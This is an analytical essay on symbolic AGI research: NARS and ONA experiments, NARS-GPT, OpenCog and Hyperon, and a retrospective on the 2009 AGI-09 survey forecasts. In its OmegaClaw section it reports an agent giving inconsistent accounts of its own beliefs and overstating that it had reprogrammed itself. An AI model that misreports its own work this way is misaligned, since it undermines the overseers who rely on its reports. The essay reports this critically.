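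The clear difference between ONA and Q-learning is in the first version of Pong, where the bat keeps moving after a "left" action until another action changes that. The result of doing nothing therefore depends on an earlier action. Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what comes next, and it never learned to use "stop". ONA looks for patterns in the 20 most recent events, and it learned to stop the bat in seven of its ten runs. This is an advantage when a designer does not know in advance which information will matter. However, a designer who noticed the problem could have supplied the missing information by adding the bat's direction of movement to the Q-learner's input.

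These are very small problems. In Space Invaders, each program's only input was whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or straight ahead, so neither program had to find the enemy on a screen. Each had four actions to choose from, which makes twelve combinations to learn. Hammer, who developed ONA, also discusses an earlier comparison with more advanced reinforcement learning methods on balancing a pole, but the programs in that comparison had different inputs, which weakened the result. The 2022 experiments show that a reasoning system can learn simple behaviour about as well as a basic learning algorithm, but not how it would compare with a neural network that learns from images.

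ONA has also controlled a physical robot. Johansson and Hammer (2026), in *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, describe an earlier trial in which ONA combined information from a camera and touch sensors and chose the robot's movements in real time. It adapted without reprogramming when a bottle fell over or was moved by a person. They give no success rate.

### Lessons from the animal laboratory

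Johansson and Hammer work mainly on a series of experiments modelled on studies of learning in animals and people. In the simplest, they showed ONA coloured lights and rewarded it for choosing correctly. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025) gives an example in which a single rewarded choice produces a rule with frequency 1 and a confidence of only 0.19. As evidence accumulated in the experiment, confidence rose to around 0.7 and ONA reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers reversed the rewards, its accuracy dropped, then recovered within a few trials.

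The second study tested whether ONA could learn the idea of sameness. ONA practised choosing whichever of two colours matched a sample, using only green and blue. It formed a rule with a variable in place of the colour, and then scored 100% on red and yellow, for which it had never been rewarded.

In the third study, ONA learned to press the same button for two stimuli, A1 and B1. The researchers then retrained it to press a new button for A1. ONA pressed the new button for B1 too, without being trained to, because it had inferred that the two stimuli were equivalent. The fourth study added cues meaning "same" and "opposite". After training on how A related to B and to C, ONA correctly inferred every relation between B and C, including that two things opposite to a third are the same as each other. Guessing would have scored 50%.

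The researchers gave ONA a mechanism for detecting equivalent stimuli before the third study and one for naming and combining relations before the fourth. ONA still had to learn which stimuli went together and what the cues meant, but its designers supplied part of its ability to draw the conclusions in these two studies. The sameness rule is better evidence for the original logic, which already included variables.

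Each task used between two and six stimuli, and ONA received them as ready-made symbols. An LLM handles contracts, computer programs and medical questions in ordinary language, a range that no NARS implementation has approached. An LLM could probably also solve the colour-matching task from a few examples in its context window. But ONA keeps the rule it learned in memory after the examples have gone, along with a count of the evidence for it, and can correct the rule on the next trial. The experiments test this lasting learning, but on too small a scale to show whether it would work with millions of beliefs.

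### NARS-GPT

NARS's narrow input is the most obvious limitation for an LLM to fix, since otherwise someone has to write everything in Narsese. *NARS-GPT*, a system by Peter Isaev and Patrick Hammer, uses GPT-4 as a translator between English and ONA.

When a user states a fact, GPT-4 turns the sentence into a logical form and ONA stores it. The system compares new terms with existing ones using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that it does not create separate concepts for words with nearly the same meaning. ONA then draws inferences, calculates truth values and maintains the long-term memory. When the user asks a question, the system selects a limited number of beliefs that are recent or close in meaning to the question and puts them into GPT-4's prompt with their certainty. Beliefs with a frequency below 0.5 appear in negative form.

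Suppose a user says that Lily is a swan, that Lily is white and that Greg is a swan, then asks what colour Greg is. If each fact has the value (1.0, 0.9), induction gives "swans are white" at (1.0, 0.45), and deduction then gives "Greg is white" at (1.0, 0.40). The answer is a reasonable guess, but its confidence is low because it is based on one swan. NARS-GPT can also list the memories behind a conclusion. Its stored knowledge persists between conversations and can grow beyond GPT-4's context window.

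Any gain in accuracy is less clear. The project includes scripts that give NARS-GPT and GPT-4 the same questions from bAbI, a set of simple reading tests, including a task very like the one about Greg. Its public description reports no scores. The benefits it does describe, lasting memory and traceable evidence, follow from the design but also depend on the translation. If GPT-4 misreads a sentence, ONA will reason from the wrong premise and attach a confidence that reflects the evidence but not the chance of a misreading.

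Gabriel and Wang (2026) focus on that translation step in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*. They assembled 1,000 short reasoning problems in English, each with a version in standard logic, a version in Narsese and a label of true, false or uncertain. In one problem, the premises are that Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and that anyone who does both is artistic. The conclusion to be judged is that he is not innovative, and the correct label is "uncertain" because none of the premises is about innovation.

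A program converts the standard logic into Narsese, and ONA runs for 20 cycles before it receives the question. Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA's answer matched the correct label. ONA therefore gets all 1,000 problems in the collection right, so its score doesn't measure how often it would succeed on new ones. The collection can test whether an LLM's translations work when ONA runs them.

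Some of the conversions are crude. "If A, then B or C" becomes two rules, one concluding B and the other C, which together make a stronger claim than the original. The researchers label a statement "true" if its frequency is 0.5 or more and ignore confidence, so a statement with equal evidence for and against it is labelled true. They also trained a small language model, Phi-2, to predict the labels directly from English. They call its behaviour encouraging but give no accuracy figures, and the model does not produce Narsese.

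### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Wang remains unconvinced that LLMs are an alternative to this work. In a 2025 talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, he argued that they solve reasoning problems without a reasoning mechanism. But he is willing to use them as tools, and in the same talk he listed NARS-GPT among his group's current projects.

At the *NARS Workshop* (2025), part of the AGI conference in Reykjavík, Tangrui Li proposed two closer combinations. The first would build the logic into a neural network to keep the network's outputs consistent. In the second, a NARS-based system would observe what happens when an LLM controls a robot and learn the meaning of commands such as "go left" from the results. Christian Hahm presented a way to tune NARS by evolutionary search, so researchers don't have to adjust its settings by hand for every experiment. Wang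 spoke about self-control, in which NARS treats some steps of its own reasoning as actions it can choose.

Even the basic treatment of goals is still changing. In July 2026, Xu, a researcher in Wang's department, showed that a common way of representing avoidance can make a system do what it should avoid. In his example, pressing a button while a light is on leads to pain 70% of the time, but 90% of all presses end without pain. If the programmer expresses "avoid pain" as the goal "no pain", NARS looks for actions that are usually followed by no pain, and pressing the button is one of them. That rule has a higher frequency than the rule that pressing the button while the light is on leads to pain, so the system may press it even when the light is on.

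Xu's remedy is a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for events the system should avoid. An action that leads to pain then becomes something to avoid, but an action doesn't gain support merely because no pain follows it. He checked the new rules on four minimal cases. He also questioned whether existing programs, including ONA, have well-justified formulas for calculating how strongly to pursue a goal.

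According to *Scope and Boundary*, a summary from Wang's university course on AGI, the remaining work includes implementing the upper levels of the logic (for language, mathematics, sensorimotor skills and self-control), "testing, tuning, educating", and integration with LLMs and robots. In spring 2026, students on the course were using NARS for a medical diagnosis recommender and to choose basketball players.

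## OpenCog: many algorithms on one shared memory

Whereas Wang built NARS around a single logic, Ben Goertzel's OpenCog combines probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary learning and other methods that AI researchers usually develop separately. These methods all read and change the same store of knowledge. Goertzel expected that methods too weak to produce general intelligence alone could do so by helping one another.

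The two men had worked together on an earlier system. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project back to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run large numbers of self-organising agents across the internet. The computers of the time could not support it. In its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, algorithms took turns working on a central store of knowledge, which suited ordinary computers better. The Novamente team, which included Wang, found some practical uses for it in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the team released large parts of the code as open source under the name OpenCog.

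*OpenCog* (Hart and Goertzel, 2008), presented at the Memphis conference, described a framework with a knowledge store, a scheduler that gives each algorithm its turn, and a way to plug in new algorithms. The framework does not specify which algorithms an intelligent system needs. Goertzel proposed these in a design called CogPrime. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) argued that a completed system would develop human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a reasonably rich world. Goertzel described the argument as qualitative, and nobody had completed such a system.

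### The AtomSpace

OpenCog's shared store is the AtomSpace, a graph whose nodes and links are called Atoms. One node might stand for Ana and another for the concept "courier", with a link recording that Ana is a courier. A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links, whereas a link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes. Links can therefore also represent "Ben believes that Ana is a courier" or an if–then rule. Procedures can be Atoms too.

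Atoms carry two kinds of numbers. A truth value gives the probability of a statement and the amount of evidence for it, and an attention value gives the Atom's current priority for processing time. The algorithms communicate by changing what is in the AtomSpace. If one adds a link, the others can use it immediately.

Goertzel, like Soar's designers, took from cognitive psychology the idea that a mind has several types of memory. Soar gives each type its own store and retrieval method, while OpenCog represents them all as Atoms. This shared format avoids translating knowledge between stores, but it has to suit algorithms with very different needs.

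### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's main reasoning system. Its links have a strength, which is a conditional probability. Suppose that 20% of a town's residents are cyclists and 30% own a helmet of some kind. Among the cyclists, 90% own a helmet, and 80% of the town's couriers are cyclists. PLN can estimate how many couriers own a helmet. With *A* for couriers, *B* for cyclists and *C* for helmet owners, the deduction formula is

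*s*AC = *s*AB × *s*BC + (1 − *s*AB)(*s*C − *s*B × *s*BC)/(1 − *s*B)

Here *s*AB is the share of couriers who cycle, *s*B is the share of all residents who cycle, and so on. The first part is the share of couriers who cycle and own a helmet, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The second part covers couriers who don't cycle, so PLN needs the rate of helmet ownership among non-cyclists. In a town of 1,000 people, 300 own a helmet, including 180 of the 200 cyclists. That leaves 120 owners among the 800 non-cyclists, or 15%. The second part is therefore 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and adding it to the first part gives an estimate of 0.75.

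The formula assumes that couriers who cycle are as likely to own a helmet as other cyclists, and that couriers who don't cycle are as likely to own one as other non-cyclists. That is, *A* and *C* must be independent given *B* and also given not-*B*. If the couriers who don't cycle all ride motorbikes and wear helmets, the true figure is 0.92. PLN could not detect the mistake from the four input numbers and would need direct evidence about couriers to correct it.

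NARS, which does not use background rates, would give a frequency of 0.72. The two logics differ more when the first link is weak. If only 10% of couriers cycled, PLN would estimate 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225, while NARS would give 0.09 with very low confidence. But a system new to a subject may have to guess the rates PLN needs, and the guesses can contradict each other. If only 10% of the residents owned helmets, there could not be 180 cyclists with helmets, and the formula would give a negative number of non-cyclists with helmets.

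PLN can also reverse a link with Bayes' rule. If 80% of couriers are cyclists, 5% of residents are couriers and 20% of residents are cyclists, then the share of cyclists who are couriers is 0.8 × 0.05/0.2 = 0.2. PLN can combine such reversals with deduction to generalise from cases and infer likely explanations.

### MOSES

Logic is a slow way to invent a new procedure or find a pattern in thousands of measurements. OpenCog uses MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search), which Moshe Looks developed, for these tasks. MOSES searches for small programs that score well on a given task.

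Suppose biologists want a rule that distinguishes patients from healthy people by the activity of their genes. MOSES might start with a simple program, "gene 1 is active". It first puts the program into a standard form, to avoid testing the same rule written in different ways. It then lists possible changes, such as adding "and gene 2 is inactive", and tries combinations of them. It scores each new program by the number of people the program classifies correctly, and uses the best ones as starting points for further rounds.

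A biologist can read the resulting rule, but the search can become very large. Twenty optional conditions, each present or absent, allow more than a million programs. MOSES therefore depends on good guidance about which changes to try.

### An economy of attention

PLN, like NARS, needs a way to select which inferences to make. NARS uses priorities, while OpenCog uses an artificial economy called economic attention allocation (ECAN). Atoms in this economy hold two currencies. Short-term importance determines which Atoms the algorithms work on now, and long-term importance determines which Atoms stay in memory.

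Importance works as a currency in OpenCog. An Atom loses some of it as rent for each cycle it stays in the focus of attention, and gains some as a wage when it helps the system achieve a goal. If rent is 2 units a cycle and the wage is 20, an Atom has to be useful about once every ten cycles to break even. Atoms also pass some of their importance along links, so attention to "courier" can spread to "parcel". The total amount of importance is limited, so when some Atoms gain it, others lose it.

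Setting the right wages is the difficult part. If a robot finds its keys after a thousand small inferences, the system has to work out which of them contributed. If it paid Atoms just for being active, its attention would stay on active but useless knowledge.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel's main argument for combining these methods is "cognitive synergy". When one method gets stuck, it should be able to pass the problem to another that works on a different kind of knowledge. Goertzel and colleagues think the human brain similarly translates a problem from one kind of memory to another when it gets stuck.

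When a virtual dog is learning to fetch, MOSES alone might fail because there are too many possible sequences of movements. PLN could use the fact that the owner rewards the dog for bringing things to suggest sequences that end at the owner's feet, leaving MOSES far fewer to search. The successful program would then give PLN new facts to reason about. ECAN would direct both methods towards the ball and the owner instead of the furniture.

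Many AI systems gain from combining methods. Cognitive synergy is the stronger claim that when one method gets stuck, others can help often enough, and on enough kinds of problem, to produce general intelligence. Goertzel's team has described these interactions using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the relations between them. A formal description can help programmers connect the methods, but is not evidence of how much the connections improve performance.

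Measuring synergy requires testing the parts separately and together. Suppose a basic system solves 40 of 100 problems. Adding one method raises the score to 50, and adding only the other raises it to 55. If the two effects add up, a system with both methods should solve 65. If it solves 75, the extra ten come from combining the methods.

In 2026, a week after the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel proposed this kind of comparison in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. He admitted that his team did not yet have a battery of cognitive tests to run it on. The battery he proposed includes mazes, a robot's garden, software repair, mathematics and a simulated society. For each test, researchers would first tune a few specialised programs to find out how well narrow methods can do and whether the test has easy shortcuts. They would then add mechanisms to an existing agent one at a time, keeping only those that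 helped. Goertzel acknowledged that the mechanisms might not produce synergy.

The theory also makes partial progress hard to interpret. Goertzel thinks performance might jump only when all of about twenty key mechanisms work together, so a disappointing system with nineteen of them could be either nearly finished or a dead end. He argues that a worthwhile mechanism should still improve some scores as soon as it is added, even if it lowers others. That is a reasonable test for individual mechanisms, but twenty mechanisms have more than a million possible combinations, so researchers can test only a few and could miss the one that matters.

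### Virtual pets, robots and genes

Goertzel planned to reach AGI through a series of applications. The title of his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, listed the stages as "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond" (The New Atlantis, 2009). In 2006 he had suggested that ten years could be enough to reach a "positive Singularity" if people really tried.

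The first stage produced working software. *AGI 2008* (2008), a list of the Memphis papers, includes one by Goertzel and seven colleagues on teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, an interview with Dambrot (2011), Goertzel described a virtual dog that learned tricks by imitation and reinforcement on another game platform. He found the setting useful but limited.

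Goertzel's next project was a two-year collaboration with Hong Kong Polytechnic University, funded by the Hong Kong government and his company Novamente. The team built a world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. An agent could use the blocks to make ladders, towers or statues, and the programmers did not have to simulate awkward materials such as sand. Goertzel had wanted a virtual preschool with a sandbox and Play-Doh, but thought it would take too much game development. He hoped to have an OpenCog character in a commercial game by the end of the project, where it would earn money for research and perhaps learn from millions of players.

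OpenCog's researchers later returned to Minecraft with ROCCA, an agent that learns with a pattern miner and reasons with PLN. OpenCog's public description of its old code lists ROCCA along with software for humanoid robots. One of these programs, Ghost, is a chatbot that can use visual input and control a robot's movements. Another, OpenPsi, combines a system for choosing actions with a model of human psychological states, two ideas its developers describe as unrelated.

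The best-known robot in this line of work is Sophia, which Goertzel worked on with David Hanson of Hanson Robotics. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recalls emphasising that Sophia ran some interesting AI programs but was less capable and self-aware than it appeared. Many people ignored him and assumed it was as human as it looked. Sophia's public conversations are therefore poor evidence of what OpenCog could do.

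By 2011, Goertzel was using machine learning to analyse genetic data. He told Dambrot that he would like to add OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning and concept learning within a couple of years. Even with those additions, the software would have been far from an artificial bioscientist, which would need to choose questions, form hypotheses and plan experiments.

These projects show that OpenCog's components could run in several settings, but their descriptions include no scores. They also include no comparison of the full system with a simpler one, such as the dog with ordinary reinforcement learning alone or the chatbot without PLN, so we can't tell how much the integrative design contributed.

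### Why OpenCog fell short of its plans

By 2021 much of the original code was obsolete. The project's developers had moved the most active parts, including the AtomSpace, into separate repositories. They warned that some of the remaining code would not compile and that some tests failed. They called the project "very far from" AGI and described it as a laboratory of devices ranging from well polished to mostly broken.

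Goertzel and colleagues say a new version was needed mainly for engineering reasons, because OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a deep learning library, to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural software, especially when the latter ran on graphics processors. As early as 2011, Goertzel was also considering how to divide an AtomSpace among a thousand computers, which is difficult because a single chain of reasoning might need Atoms from many of them.

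Funding was also a problem. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored several developers in 2008 but later stopped. Other support came from the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics and the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation. Goertzel said in 2011 that most of the funding had been for commercial applications, not just research. A customer who pays for a game character or a genetic analysis wants that product to work, whether or not it advances the shared architecture.

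The developers' assessment suggests that integration was also a problem. Goertzel gave a reason in 2026, when he discussed people asking AI agents to turn dozens of research papers into one AGI program. A component that works in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment to work at full scale, including changes to how it represents knowledge and interacts with other components. Adjusting dozens of them at once, he wrote, becomes "an intractable global optimization problem". OpenCog's programmers faced much the same problem without AI agents.

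Other researchers doubted that many separate methods were necessary. Wang proposed a single logic whose operations already share the same assumptions. Many deep learning researchers preferred to enlarge one general learning system and let training produce the connections between its abilities. Goertzel and colleagues partly agree with the deep learning researchers. They take the success of LLMs as evidence that a large increase in scale can transform a method, and they hope to transform logic and evolutionary learning in the same way.

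Nobody built CogPrime in full, so its failure to reach AGI does not prove that the design is wrong. But the lack of money is only a partial excuse, because funders have little to judge when a design's greatest promised benefits come only after most of its parts are working. LLM developers could show better performance with each larger model and use it to raise money for the next.

### Hyperon and MeTTa

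Around 2020 the developers began planning a nearly complete rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon. It keeps the AtomSpace and the idea of cognitive synergy but adds a new programming language, MeTTa (Meta Type Talk).

MeTTa programs are part of the AtomSpace, so an AI system can search, reason about and rewrite its own procedures in the same way as its facts. Potapov explains that this would be much harder if the procedures were in Python, because the system could run the code but would not have it as knowledge to reason over. Goertzel was initially wary of creating a new language because he had seen AI researchers do so to make their work easier and then spend most of their careers on the language.

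MeTTa's central operation is pattern matching. This example is adapted from one by Potapov:

```
(Fact (Sailor Ana))
(Implies (Sailor $x) (Swimmer $x))
! (match &self (, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a)) (Inferred $b))
```

The first line states that Ana is a sailor, and the second that all sailors are swimmers. The third line searches for a rule and a fact that satisfies its condition, and the exclamation mark makes MeTTa run this search immediately. The first two lines match if *x* is Ana, so MeTTa returns "(Inferred (Swimmer Ana))". This inference doesn't use probabilities, but programmers can also write PLN's rules in MeTTa.

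The same mechanism can run a definition in either direction. In another of Potapov's examples, frogs are green, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and Fritz does both. MeTTa can infer that Fritz is green, and it can also return Fritz in response to a query for something green. For Sam, whose habits are unknown, it returns the unresolved conditions, that Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false".

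Programmers can also connect MeTTa to outside software, from ordinary arithmetic to a whole neural network. A MeTTa program can inspect its own rules but not the inside of these components. The language's flexibility also causes problems. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, describes a programmer who used a comma to mean a pair of items. When the team gave the comma a special meaning in searches, that programmer's code stopped working.

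Speed is another concern. During the pandemic, Goertzel worked out how to express OpenCog's main algorithms, at least approximately, as variations on a few operations that build up and break down graph structures. Making those operations faster should speed up all of the algorithms. Patrick Hammer, the developer of ONA, has since written PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into the older logic language Prolog. In early 2026, *MeTTa language transpiler* reported that PeTTa was on average at least about 500 times as fast as the main Hyperon interpreter. That interpreter lacked most of the usual optimisations, so the result is weak evidence of how PeTTa would compare with other fast languages, but the speedup makes larger experiments much more practical. Hammer and Peter Isaev already use PeTTa to combine neural networks with NARS-based reasoning in mobile robots.

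### Releases and announcements

OpenCog still describes Hyperon as "active pre-alpha", an early stage of software development. Version 0.2.10, released in February 2026, was still the latest in late October. It mainly added documentation and a specification of the language, according to *Releases*, the notes published by TrueAGI, a company involved in the project. Earlier updates fixed errors in the interpreter, reduced memory use and added Windows support. The notes contain no results from tests of reasoning or learning.

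The research publications mostly cover the design and its mathematics. Greg Meredith and several MeTTa developers formally described how the language runs programs. At a 2022 workshop, Jonathan Warrell used MeTTa to implement a form of set theory in which sets can contain themselves. Goertzel and colleagues call their long 2023 overview an informal text. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), in the AGI-25 proceedings, presents the system as a practical path to beneficial AGI and superintelligence.

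Much of the publicity for Hyperon comes from SingularityNET, which Goertzel leads, and its partners in the ASI Alliance. They share a cryptocurrency and develop AI services that run on blockchains, so they have a financial interest in optimistic news about Hyperon. In late 2025 they promoted a "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1". IT Brief Australia quoted Goertzel calling it a place for developers and researchers to experiment and collaborate. When Sandra (2025) asked on the project's forum what the alpha version covered, a respondent listed versions of the AtomSpace and interpreters for MeTTa. The respondent's quick answer was "not yet" when asked whether the alpha could run on the alliance's test network.

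Other promotion went further, including an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, which claimed that Hyperon was already supporting game pilots, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robots. The article described the parts as interacting fluidly but offered no measurements. The list is not evidence that the old roadmap's goals had been met, since a pilot can be anything from a brief demonstration to a useful product.

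### OmegaClaw

In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues expected that LLMs could become important parts of Hyperon, although they had not designed it around them. Potapov described two possible arrangements. In the first, an LLM could use the AtomSpace as an external memory that it can search and rewrite. In the second, explicit knowledge and reasoning could control the whole system and call on LLMs for particular skills. He preferred the second for Hyperon, and he thought that adding a knowledge graph and a reasoner to an existing LLM would probably not be enough for human-level AGI.

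OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon system that ordinary people can easily talk to, is closer to the first arrangement. Initially developed by Hammer, it is an agent that runs continuously and keeps its memories between conversations. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* describes a core of about 200 lines of MeTTa around an LLM, by default one of Anthropic's Claude models. The developers label it experimental and advise users to run it in isolation, because it can execute commands and delete files. A partner's guide, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, explains that the LLM decides when to use two reasoning engines, PLN and the logic from NARS. Goertzel judged in 2023 that LLM-led hybrids, the class OmegaClaw belongs to, could not reach human-level AGI by themselves.

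Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is not human-level AGI and uses only a modest amount of Hyperon's machinery, but he sees signs of reflection in an agent called Max Botnick. He gave it a mathematical paper on honesty that he had written with the help of several LLMs. The agent objected that the paper's method could not correct false beliefs that a system was unable to detect, and proposed regular checks for contradictions between different parts of its memory. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about such checks.

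The objection was good, but the agent's evidence for it was less convincing. The agent first reported that five of its seven beliefs about itself had been inflated, and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed them. It later reported that the colleague had caught two of the seven, and it used that fraction, 0.286, as a measurement for the theorem. Goertzel presents the number as an observation of the agent's behaviour without discussing the discrepancy between the two reports.

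He also writes in the article's subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". When he asked about this a few days after the conversation, the agent replied that it had built and validated much of the code but was not yet running it in its main loop. Goertzel did not give the same task to the underlying LLM with ordinary notes in place of the AtomSpace, so it is unclear from the conversation whether Hyperon made any difference. His proposed test battery could be used to find out, because it measures the effect of each mechanism added to an OmegaClaw system.

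## Forecasts made at the 2009 conference and in the 2012 roadmap

Many of Goertzel's colleagues shared his belief that general intelligence would come from combining methods. In March 2009, he surveyed them at the second AGI conference, AGI-09, with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and Seth Baum. They asked about combining methods, when AGI would arrive, and whether more money would bring it sooner. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), published in a forecasting journal, reports the results, and enough has happened since to check several of the answers.

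### Who answered

Twenty-one people took part, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) for *h+ Magazine*. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at information technology or independent AI organisations, two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit organisation, and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research themselves.

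Respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would be reached. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by a group that collects AI forecasts, treats the best guesses as 50% estimates.

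The median answers for the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the 50% dates for third-grade work and Nobel-quality science, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the 50% date for superhuman AI.

| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
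| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Reached by 2023 at the latest |
| Turing test | 2040 | Passed in conversations of 5 and 15 minutes |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Arguably reached in mathematics |
| Superhuman AI | 2045 | Reached in some fields, not across the board |

AI Impacts expected the survey's dates to be too early because people who attend an AGI conference are likely to think AGI is feasible. Elhefnawy (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the survey, also guessed that the respondents would err towards optimism. Müller and Bostrom add that the survey was not anonymous and that its response rate is unknown.

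Their own poll in 2012 and 2013 gives some idea of the size of the bias. They asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended the 2012 AGI conference or its sister event on risks, and 2050 among highly cited AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the AGI group also had the highest response rate, about 65% compared with 31% of everyone invited.

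The sample was also small. By Elhefnawy's count, eleven of the 21 respondents expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine said "never". The median is the eleventh answer in order of date, so if one of those eleven had said "never", the median would have moved out of the 2040s. The median date for passing the Turing test is not much more reliable. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the usual 95% confidence interval for that median would run from the sixth answer to the sixteenth, or from the 2020s to some time after 2049. The survey is therefore poor evidence of when AI would reach these milestones, or even of the community's average view. It is more useful as a record of what some well-informed members believed and why.

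### Passing for human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in its classic three-party form. A judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes decided which was the person. The 284 participants, 126 of them students at the University of California San Diego and the rest recruited online, each took part in eight rounds.

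The researchers gave the language models detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had these instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 56%, about what a perfect imitation would get. With only a basic prompt stating that they were in a Turing test, the two models scored 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

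The AGI-09 respondents had in mind a Turing test longer than five minutes. When some of them asked which version the question meant, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long one, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. One respondent, who later blogged about the survey under the magazine article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), had always assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, the brain and AI well enough to expose a weak machine fairly quickly.

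Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that GPT-5 scored 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama's score was the same as in the shorter test, so the ten extra minutes do not seem to have helped the judges much in identifying it. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but they are different models and faced different judges.

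The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that none of this shows a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he also says the test measures human gullibility, not intelligence. Most of the judges made small talk, which doesn't test a machine very hard. However, *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the five-minute transcripts, notes that participants who said they knew a lot about LLMs or used chatbots often were not consistently better at the task. That weakens Marcus's point a little, though knowing about LLMs is different from having practised detecting them.

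Stricter versions of the test have been proposed. Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass one by 2029. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. In October 2025, the community estimate for the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) on the forecasting site Metaculus was May 2029.

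If the short tests count, the milestone came about 15 years before the survey's median date. But interpolating between the respondents' 10% date of 2020 and their 50% date of 2040 gives roughly a one-in-five chance of a pass by 2025, and nine of the 21 had expected one in ten to twenty years, which meant the 2020s. If only an hour with expert judges counts, the forecast cannot yet be judged, though 2040 now looks late.

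### Schoolwork and science

The third-grade milestone is the easiest to score. By 2023 GPT-4 was passing examinations meant for university applicants and trainee lawyers, so it could easily have passed a test for eight-year-olds. One respondent had warned that a machine might pass such a test "by advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a child. That is a fair description of what happened, although the same advances also let models pass tests far above the third-grade level.

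Nobel-quality science is harder to judge, partly because the phrase can describe either a discovery or the process of making one. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and the scientists who built it chose the problem.

A 2026 result in mathematics is a better match. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how much time computers need for certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and biologists and chemists also have to run experiments, but the work is arguably of that standard and arrived 19 years before the survey's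 median date for Nobel-quality science. A third of the respondents had expected the milestone by the 2020s.

Despite the warnings about optimism, the forecasts for these three milestones were, if anything, too cautious. Mainstream researchers did worse, though on a question about a much higher standard that machines have still not met. At AI@50, a conference in 2006 for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those polled said it would be more than 50 years before machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses, asking about the automation of labour instead of a machine that can do most professions moved the median by more than 69 years.

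### The order of the milestones

Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, and so far they have been right, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. The median forecasts put the Turing test first. This seemed natural because people can hold a conversation decades before they do prize-winning research, if they ever do any. But some respondents thought Nobel-level research would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test. One argued that a machine pretending to be a person has to "skillfully hide" its "mental superiorities". Another said that it needs all the intelligence of a Nobel-level machine and must also fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion.

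The experiments support their account of the difficulty. The judges tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informality as signs of a person. GPT-4.5 had plenty of knowledge but failed until someone told it how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out what that takes.

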